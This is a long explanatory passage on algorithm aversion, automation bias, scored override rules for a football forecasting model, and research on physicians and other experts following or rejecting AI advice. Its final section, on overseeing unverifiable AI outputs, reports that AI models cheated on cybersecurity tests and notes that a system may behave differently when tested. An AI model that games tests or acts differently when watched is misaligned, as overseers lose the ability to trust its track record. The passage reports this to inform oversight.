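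Fildes and Goodwin describe one company that never fitted its statistical methods to sales more than three years old, because staff believed the trends had been different then. Nobody seems to have tested that belief. Forecasters sometimes used only the last six months of data, which gave the software little chance of finding a pattern, and then corrected the poor forecasts by hand.

Even fixing real mistakes can bias the model if the builder looks for them only when they dislike a forecast. Suppose 20 of a season's forecasts each use a mistyped input, and half of those errors push the forecast toward the builder's view while the other half push it away. A builder who checks only the forecasts they disagree with will fix only the ten errors that pushed the forecast away. The model will then seem to confirm the builder's judgment more often than it should.

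The remedy is to check the inputs for every match before looking at any forecast. If the builder finds a mistake afterwards, they can correct it and act on the new forecast, but the log should count this as an override of the original. Changes to the model's settings should wait until the next round. A useful test is whether the builder would have made the same change if the model had agreed with them.

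### A rule for overrides that can be scored

The evidence supports allowing a few overrides for strong reasons and keeping score. A football builder could adopt this rule:

1. Write down your own forecast before seeing the model's.
2. Override only because of a specific fact that someone else could check and that the model has no input for.
3. Estimate how far that fact alone should move the model's forecast. If the answer is less than 10 points, leave the forecast alone.
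4. Record the fact and the new forecast before kickoff.
5. After 20 overrides, add up the gains and losses. If the total is below zero, stop acting on overrides, but keep recording the ones you would have made.

The gain from one override is the model's Brier score minus the score of the new forecast:

(X − m)² − (X − o)²

where o is the forecast after the override. If the builder cuts 62% to 25% because of the virus and the home side fails to win, the gain is 0.32. If the teenagers win, the loss is 0.42.

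The third step rules out an override for the goalkeeper's finger, which moves the forecast by only 5 points. It also stops the builder from using the finger as an excuse to cut the forecast from 62% to 45%. The 10-point minimum is a judgment call, but some minimum is necessary because the builder could never find out whether small overrides work. Suppose either the builder's new forecasts or the model's original ones are exactly right. The better forecaster will be ahead about 91% of the time after 20 overrides of 30 points each, but only 59% of the time after 20 overrides of 5 points each, which is little better than chance.

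Being ahead after 20 overrides doesn't prove skill. A builder who takes the bail judges as a guide might start by giving their overrides a 10% chance of helping. If they are ahead after 20 overrides of 30 points, that chance rises only to about 53%. If they are still ahead after 40, it is about 79%. Collecting that many overrides could take several seasons, since real broken-leg cases are rare.

When the same reason for overriding the model keeps recurring, the builder can add it to the model. If missing goalkeepers come up every few weeks, the builder can collect every past match in which a first-choice goalkeeper was absent, estimate the effect and add it to the next version as an input. The model will then make the same adjustment every time, including for teams the builder likes, and a missing goalkeeper will no longer be a permitted reason to override it.

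## Why do people abandon models that outperform them?

A builder can follow a strict rule for single overrides and still abandon the whole model after one Saturday of bad predictions. This is algorithm aversion if the builder's own forecasts are less accurate than the model's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that tested one likely cause, seeing the model make mistakes.

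### Watching a model make mistakes

In three of the experiments, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about a real student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted, as a percentile, how successful the student had been compared with classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and number of major airports. A statistical model did the same tasks using the same facts.

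Four of the experiments split people into four groups. The first made 10 or 15 practice predictions and saw the right answers, the second saw the model's predictions and the right answers, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's.

| Task | Rival to the model | Average error (person / model) | Average bonus (person / model) | Drop in share choosing the model |
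|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Oneself | 26.6 / 22.1 percentiles | $1.38 / $1.78 | 40 points |
| Airline passengers | Oneself | 8.9 / 4.5 ranks | $0.31 / $0.48 | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Oneself | 8.3 / 4.3 ranks | $0.30 / $0.49 | 15 points |
| Students | Another participant | 26.6 / 22.0 percentiles | $1.38 / $1.79 | 23 points |

The last column compares people who saw both sets of results with people who never saw the model's. Its figures are rough estimates from the published test statistics.

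Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had watched the model do better. In the first experiment, even the people who had watched it do better were over 30 percentage points less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results. In the first airline experiment, the drop in this group could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), but it appeared again in the larger repeat.

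In the student task, choosing the person over the model cost participants an average of about 40 cents out of a possible $10, which some may have thought a fair price for using their own predictions. But in the airline task, it cost them over a third of their expected bonus.

People were partly right to lose confidence in the model. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Those who had seen both sets of results expected 16 for the model and 9 for themselves, which was more realistic, but they still expected the model to do better.

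Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen its results, but only 55% did if they had. The rest still bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people put up with erratic human forecasters for a better chance of an exceptionally good forecast. That may explain some aversion to models, but not the choices of those 45%, who thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

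An easy target also makes people overrate themselves. In one of the student experiments, some participants earned a bonus for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5. The first group was more confident in its own predictions, but no more confident in the model's, and chose the model less often. Someone who builds a football model and counts a forecast as right whenever the favorite wins will often be right, and may feel more skilled than their Brier score justifies.

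### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that participants were much more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, and that their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the change they were allowed to make hardly mattered.

Small adjustments to a good forecast do little harm to its accuracy. If the model's 62% is exactly right, a builder who may move it by up to 3 points adds at most 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. A builder who abandons the model and uses 45% instead adds 0.0289, about 32 times as much. Small adjustments rarely improve a good forecast, but they may be worth allowing if the builder would otherwise stop using the model.

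Other remedies have had modest effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting worked best, at 0.55. One promising example was telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful, though that would probably make people use a bad model more, too.

### When people prefer the algorithm

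*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The weight on the advice is the fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the person closed. In the first entry of the football log, the builder went from 45% to 57% after the model gave 62%, so the weight was 12/17, or 71%.

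In one experiment, everyone received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. Half read that it came from people, and half read that it came from an algorithm.

| What people estimated | Weight on "people" | Weight on "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 21% | 37% |
| How attractive one person would find another | 26% | 38% |

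When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because nobody in Logg's experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. One experiment reused the airline task. Before seeing any predictions, 88% of participants chose to base their bonus on the model's predictions rather than another participant's, and 66% chose the model's over their own. People therefore seem willing to start with a model, but less so when it would replace their own judgment.

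People can prefer an algorithm and still trust it too little. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 other people. They should have given their own guess almost no weight against that many, but they moved only 34% of the way toward the advice.

Expertise made people less open to any advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's than to advice labeled as other people's, while the professionals largely ignored both. With the algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. The advice gave this a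 12% chance and it happened, so people who ignored the advice may well have made more accurate forecasts.

### What decides between the two?

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI.

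According to this account, builders are likely to favor a model's football forecasts, as with sales forecasts, at least until they see a few bad misses. On this view, the misses lower their opinion of the model's ability and so turn appreciation into aversion. But lost confidence can't be the full explanation, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model's results put people off using it by more than that loss could account for.

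People's preference for human advice also depends on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred a human's, while people who only judged the advice showed no significant preference. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found no algorithmic aversion when participants only judged answers to economics questions, marking them right or wrong after learning whether economists or chatbots had written them.

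Logg's participants had to act on the advice, often for money, and still favored the algorithm. The same meta-analysis suggests this is because the preference for humans weakens when a decision matters little to the person making it, as in guessing a stranger's weight for a chance at $10. A builder who has praised a model may be less willing to follow it when their own income is at stake.

Aversion also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analyzed 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, and smaller in more realistic studies. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveyed economic experiments since 2020 and concluded that people neither distrust nor favor algorithms in general. But both reviews combine many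 kinds of situations, so they can't show whether people have become more forgiving after seeing a model fail.

### The drivers who knew the streets

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a large Asian ridesharing platform, whose AI recommended where drivers should go to wait for passengers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own past experience of that place and time. They also tended to copy where other drivers went, especially when they were unsure. (The study first appeared online in 2023, so it says little about attitudes to current AI.)

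Experience can mislead drivers here because each one sees only a few such evenings, while the platform has records of thousands. Suppose a driver has waited near the stadium on three Tuesday evenings and found a passenger quickly only once. If the true chance is 60%, about a third of drivers who wait there on three evenings will have a record that bad or worse.

Even so, not every driver who ignored the advice was mistaken. The platform designed its recommendations to make the whole system efficient, and sending a driver to a quiet district might help passengers there while costing that driver money. Liu and colleagues mention this conflict of interest, though they also describe the algorithm as a tool for helping drivers choose better locations. The builder of the football model faces no such conflict, because the model only forecasts the result.

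More experienced drivers, and drivers for whom the recommendations had worked out well, copied others less and used the algorithm more. The national security professionals, by contrast, listened less than the public did. This may be because drivers can soon see how a recommendation turned out, whereas the professionals had no results to learn from.

### When is it rational to drop a model?

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that preferring a human to an algorithm is clearly a mistake only when the algorithm is better. Often nobody knows whether it is. Each error the algorithm makes is then some evidence that it isn't, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

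Suppose the builder is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that the model is sound, meaning that events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Otherwise, the model is overconfident and these events happen only 75% of the time. A miss has a 10% chance if the model is sound and a 25% chance if it is overconfident, so each miss divides the odds that the model is sound by 2.5. Each success multiplies them by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

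| Results of the model's 90% forecasts | Probability that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| None yet | 95% |
| 1 miss in 1 | 88% |
| 2 misses in 20 | 99% |
| 4 misses in 20 | 90% |
| 6 misses in 20 | 50% |
| 10 misses in 20 | 1% |

A single miss should therefore lower the builder's trust only a little. Two misses in twenty should raise it, because a sound model misses at that rate. Ten in twenty should end it if the misses are independent, but they would count for much less if all ten involved one team that had just lost its striker.

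How far a builder's confidence should fall after a miss also depends on how confident they were before it. A builder who has just written the model and is only 50% sure that it is sound should drop to 29% after one miss. If the forecast was extreme, one miss should sharply reduce confidence even in a trusted model. Suppose an event that the model gave a 99.9% chance doesn't happen, and a faulty version would miss such forecasts a fifth of the time. The miss is then 200 times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, so a builder who was 95% sure the model was sound should now be only 9% sure. They should check for an input error, such as a mistyped fixture, before trusting another forecast.

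When a model turns out to be overconfident, it is better to recalibrate it and keep using it than to go back to one's own judgment. If events the model gives a 90% chance happen 75% of the time, the model is off by 15 points, but a builder who gives the same events a 50% chance is off by 25.

A model's forecasts should be compared with those its builder would have made. Suppose the model gives the home side a 90% chance of winning, the builder gives it 80%, and the home side fails to win. That result is twice as likely under the builder's figure as under the model's. A home win is only 1.125 times as likely under the model's figure as under the builder's, so it takes about six home wins to offset one upset. A builder who remembers the upsets and forgets the routine wins will come to think that the model forecasts worse than they do, even if its probabilities are exactly right.

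### Scott Alexander and the treaty

People can also reject a forecast before any error has occurred. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander argued that AI forecasters had become about as good as the best humans, and predicted that many people would be too stubborn to listen to them. He then asked two such systems how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%.

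Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into securing such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside and remained hopeful. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his worldview.

He argued in his defence that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. People have tested them heavily on questions such as who will win an election, but much less on strange, long-term changes to society. He added that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. His argument is reasonable, and it matches Lange's first reason for not deferring.

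He applied this argument only after he disliked the treaty forecast. Earlier in the same essay, he had asked both systems whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. That question is also long-term and unlike most test questions, but he found the answers plausible, partly because a human superforecaster gave a similar figure. He could have asked her about the treaty too. A builder makes the same mistake by deciding that a match is unusual only after disliking the forecast.

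The defence also justifies discounting the forecasts, but not ignoring them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the treaty a 20% chance and thinks there is a 50% chance that the systems can be trusted on such questions. The right figure is about 1.6% if they can be trusted and 20% if they can't, which averages to about 11%. To stay at 20%, the person would have to be sure that the forecasts contained no information.

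Alexander could have accepted a low figure without giving up on the treaty. A project with a 2% chance of success can be worth the money if success would matter enough. Someone who separates how likely a project is to succeed from whether it is worth funding has less reason to resist the forecast.

### When the model is your own

None of these experiments tested people who had built the model themselves. Dietvorst's participants used a model the researchers had made, Logg's knew little about where their algorithm came from, and the drivers got their advice from the platform. Dietvorst and colleagues listed involvement in building an algorithm among the influences they had not studied.

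The closest evidence on builders is mixed. People use a model more when they can modify it, and a builder can modify everything. But people use a model less when it competes with their own judgment, and builders often know the subject well enough to have strong opinions. Builders may also see more of the model's errors than anyone else because they look for them. Pride could instead make a builder slow to drop a model that has failed. Jim Simons overrode his own firm's system when he cut positions in August 2007, but he was worried about the firm's survival, so this isn't a clear case of aversion to the model.

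Builders can test themselves, because the football log already contains the three numbers needed to calculate the weight on advice. Suppose the builder usually moves 80% of the way from their own forecast to the model's, but only 40% in the week after the model has missed badly. By the arithmetic above, one miss by a model with a good record should hardly change that weight. If the weight repeatedly halves after a bad miss, and the builder's forecasts in those weeks score worse than the model's, the builder is losing accuracy by reacting to the last result.

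## Why do people follow models that are wrong?

People sometimes follow a model when they could have seen that it was wrong. Researchers call this automation bias, and first described it in aviation. Planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews became complacent. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that people with automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

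Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person does what the machine recommends despite evidence against it. Suppose the football model has a data check that warns of suspicious inputs. A builder who doesn't notice that two club names have been swapped because the check gave no warning makes an error of omission. A builder who reads that a virus has sidelined the whole first team but still bets on the model's 62% makes an error of commission.

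Doctors have harmed patients by following a computer's wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients were given unnecessary drugs in 10%.

### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

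Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases without errors, the gap in the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

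*Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. A physician who built on a wrong diagnosis could lose points several times in one case. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that trained physicians can still follow a model that is wrong.

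Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If a senior colleague had made the same mistakes, the doctors' scores might have fallen just as far. The trial didn't test this, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT. Two more groups, given the same advice by a senior colleague, would help to test it.

| Group | In the trial? | What comparing it with the wrong-advice group would show |
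|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from ChatGPT | Yes | |
| Correct advice from ChatGPT | Yes | The total cost of the errors |
| The same wrong advice from a colleague | No | Whether doctors trust a machine's errors more than a person's |
| No advice | No | Whether wrong advice is worse than none |

The group given a colleague's advice would settle the dispute. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used a similar design with 372 Danish primary care doctors, presenting a test result of the same accuracy as either an AI's prediction or the result of a common urine test. Researchers could make the same comparison with planted errors. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, labeling advice as an algorithm's swayed the public but not the national security professionals.

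A group without advice is needed to separate two effects that the 14-point gap combines. Some physicians may have dropped a correct diagnosis, while others may have missed out on help that the first group got. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with such a baseline, in which incorrect AI advice made health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

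Experience seems to protect people only partly from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), wrong estimates from a language model lowered the accuracy of junior radiology residents but not that of advanced residents.

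Advice that misleads people when it is wrong can still be worth having. As an invented example, suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Correct advice raises their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, so the advice helps overall if it is wrong in less than a third of cases. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, they diagnose 82% correctly. Trials that plant errors in 30% or 50% of cases can show how people respond to a mistake, but not whether the tool does more harm than good.

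### When patients' results contradict the model

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, that tested whether doctors stop trusting a faulty system once they see how their patients do. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and learned immediately whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

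In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. They also gave the AI's labels an average of 3.65 out of 5 for reliability. (The second experiment didn't ask about reliability.)

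Physicians made the labels look accurate by following them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician could discover that the labels were meaningless only by comparing the two groups among patients who had received the drug.

Even that comparison gave limited evidence. A typical physician treated 27 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 others, so the difference between the two recovery rates had a standard error of about 14 points. Suppose a physician was initially 90% sure that the labels were sound, and that if they were, 80% of the highly sensitive patients and 50% of the others would recover with the drug. A 70% recovery rate in both groups is about 8.5 times as likely if the labels are meaningless, so after seeing it this physician should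 still be about 50% sure that they are sound. The physician should then expect a difference of about 15 points (half of 30), which is close to the 18.5-point difference in the physicians' ratings. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been reasonable, since the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had been validated.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. In that experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not the 118 physicians gave them the drug, so the drug was useless. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. If the drug had worked as well as in the first experiment, only about five of those untreated patients would have recovered. But the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the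 others, when the correct rating was zero.

We can't attribute the whole mistake to the AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels. But the labels account for the 20-point gap between the two ratings. Feedback alone may therefore not correct misplaced trust, especially when people's own decisions affect which outcomes they see.

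### Why people stop checking

One reason is that checking a good model feels like a waste of time. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that doctors may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, and so miss the few it does make. A builder who spends three minutes checking each forecast will find a serious error every half hour on average if one forecast in ten contains one, but only every ten hours if one in 200 does. Skipping the check may be sensible for a small bet, but not for a large one. Because errors were common in these experiments, people may be less alert when they use a good model in everyday life than the participants were.

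People also follow wrong models because the advice becomes the starting point for their own thinking. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. A builder who sees 62% before thinking about the match may look for reasons why 62% is right, then mistake those reasons for independent support.

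People may also feel less responsible for a decision that a system has recommended. If the decision turns out to be wrong, a doctor who followed the system can point to its recommendation, but one who overrode it has to defend a personal choice. Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to work within established protocols and to challenge them only for a strong reason. That is usually a good habit, but it can also keep physicians from challenging a bad system. Even with these pressures, the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial seldom followed a red alert in full.

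### Does skill fade?

Someone who relies on a model may, over time, lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centers. Doctors use a colonoscopy to examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to The Hospitalist, the centers introduced AI that detects polyps at the end of 2021, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

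Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the change (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and a drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that 19 doctors did all the examinations, and each had done more than 2,000 before.

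The study can't show that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison centers without AI, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. The randomization doesn't rule out these explanations, because it began only after the AI was introduced. The interval is about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 examinations were independent. If a few of the 19 doctors did worse for reasons specific to them, the true uncertainty is larger.

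Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but looked less carefully. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, as Scientific American reports. The difference matters because doctors can start paying attention again at once but need practice to rebuild a lost skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says that more studies are needed and that there is no established remedy for losing skill.

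Beginners face a different risk, which Liu and colleagues call never-skilling. A student who uses AI from the start may never learn to diagnose patients alone. The person who built the football model presumably learned to judge matches first, so losing that skill is the greater danger for them. They can check for this by continuing to write down their own forecasts and comparing how those forecasts score from season to season, though a small decline would take years to show up.

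### Both errors in the same team

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both following bad advice and rejecting good advice in a quiz tournament. An experiment that only plants errors in the advice can't detect the second mistake. Twenty-three experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

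The players were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When the players were wrong and an AI had the right answer, they failed to use it in 3.9% of cases. When the players were right at first, they switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of cases. They therefore trusted the AIs too little in some cases and too much in others, and advice to trust them more would probably have reduced the first error and increased the second.

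These averages hide how often the players went wrong in difficult situations. The numbers of mistakes below are calculated from the published rates.

| Players' first answer | AI answers | Cases | Mistakes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One AI agreed with the players and the other was right | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Wrong | Neither AI agreed with the players | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Right | At least one AI agreed with the players | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
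| Right | Neither AI agreed with the players | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

About half of the missed chances came from just 31 cases, in which one AI supported the players' wrong answer. Most of the abandoned correct answers came from the 62 cases in which neither AI supported the players. Both errors fit a habit of siding with the majority. This usually works, but two AI systems may agree because they share a weakness, in which case the second system adds little evidence.

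On other questions, the AIs could answer without asking, and a team could mute an AI it no longer trusted. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, teams muted too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. Teams didn't have the benefit of hindsight when they decided, and eight of the nine still gained points by muting.

Teams also got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament. They had much clearer feedback than the physicians with the meaningless labels, because a quiz question has one right answer no matter whom the team believes.

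### What helps?

Attempts to help people judge when to follow a model have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The changes researchers tried made people better at this in seven studies and worse in five, and had no clear effect in six. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not apply to doctors or model builders.

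**Judging first.** In the research that Columbia describes, people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment, which supports judging first. Liu and colleagues describe a training method in which junior doctors state their own reasoning before seeing the AI's. But people may become attached to their first answer. In the quiz, when players were confident in a wrong answer and one AI agreed with them, they failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer in 17 of 21 cases. Writing down a first forecast is still worthwhile for the football builder, who needs it for the log anyway.

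Showing an AI's confidence helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the quiz, the AIs' confidence was almost useless for deciding which of two conflicting answers to believe. But teams chose between conflicting answers on confidence alone in only about 11 cases, and were right in six.

The team that ran the Pakistani trial began testing warning cues in January 2026. Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists a planned enrollment of 50 physicians. All receive recommendations from a language model, and some also see the model's usual accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial mainly tests whether these cues make physicians less likely to accept wrong recommendations uncritically.

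Such a signal can cause errors of omission. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a red signal marks seven of the ten. A doctor who checks only the red cases will miss the other three. That helps a doctor who would have caught four of the errors without the signal, but not one who would have caught eight.

**Explanations.** Liu and colleagues report that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the quiz, players tended to trust explanations that quoted or resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. But explanations that cited specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers. A person can check a clue, and an explanation of the football model's 62% should also give the builder something to check. "The home side has had nine days of rest" is more useful than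 "the home side looks strong" because the builder can look up the date of the last match.

**Planted test errors.** *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes putting mistakes into AI output to see whether people catch them. The football builder could ask a friend to alter the inputs for 20 matches over a season and reveal each change before the builder places a bet. A builder who catches 16 of the 20 has a detection rate of 80%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If real errors affect one forecast in 200, the builder would need about 4,000 forecasts to encounter 20 of them.

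The builder also has to count the sound forecasts they reject, since someone who rejects every forecast will catch every error. A good score applies only to the kinds of mistake the friend thought of. A builder who spots swapped club names may still miss an injury report that is a week out of date. A hospital could run the same test on past cases, where a missed error can't hurt a patient.

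## How far should an overseer trust AI outputs that cannot be checked?

The builder of a football model learns every weekend whether the home sides won, but many people who oversee AI systems never get outcomes to check the outputs against. Suppose a medical charity uses a general-purpose AI system to look up the results of drug trials and to recommend which of three research proposals should get $10 million. Staff can check the trial results against the published papers in a few minutes. The charity may see in 15 years what came of the proposal it funded, but it will never see what the other two would have achieved.

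The system's overseer is the person who decides whether the charity accepts its output. Unlike the builder, the overseer may be unable to judge an output even long afterwards. The most important questions may differ from those in the system's track record, and the system may behave differently when somebody is testing it.

### The argument from track record

Suppose staff have checked 500 of the system's answers about drug trials and found 490 of them right. The overseer might then argue as follows:

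1. The system got 98% of the checked answers right.
2. It got them right by doing the task properly.
3. Choosing between research proposals is similar enough for the record to carry over.
4. The system works the same way when nobody is going to check.
5. So its recommendation is probably right, and the charity should follow it.

The 98% is reliable if staff picked the 500 answers at random, since its standard error is 0.6 percentage points. But a high score doesn't prove that a system did the task properly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 AI models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the overall pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating.

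The US standards agency, NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for a related problem, in which an AI agent solves a test using information it wouldn't have in the real setting. A football model has the same advantage when someone tests it on matches whose results are already in its data.

### Does the record carry over?

The weakest part of the argument is usually the claim that the unchecked questions are like the checked ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. One likely reason for such a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of problems marked by a program, but research proposals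 can't be marked that way.

This is early evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so a rejection alone doesn't show how far an agent falls short of an ordinary researcher. But it does show that a system can improve rapidly on verifiable tasks and still fall well short of expert standards on open-ended ones.

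A model with a good track record can perform poorly in a new setting, even when the task stays the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which did well in its developer's validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Suppose the charity's overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that the record carries over to funding decisions, in which case the system picks the best proposal 98% of the time. Otherwise, it picks the best one 60% of the time. The overall chance that its recommendation is right is then

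0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% = 87%

Checking another 5,000 answers about drug trials would make the 98% more precise, but it would hardly change the 70%, which is the source of most of the doubt. Scott Alexander had a similar doubt about the treaty forecasts.

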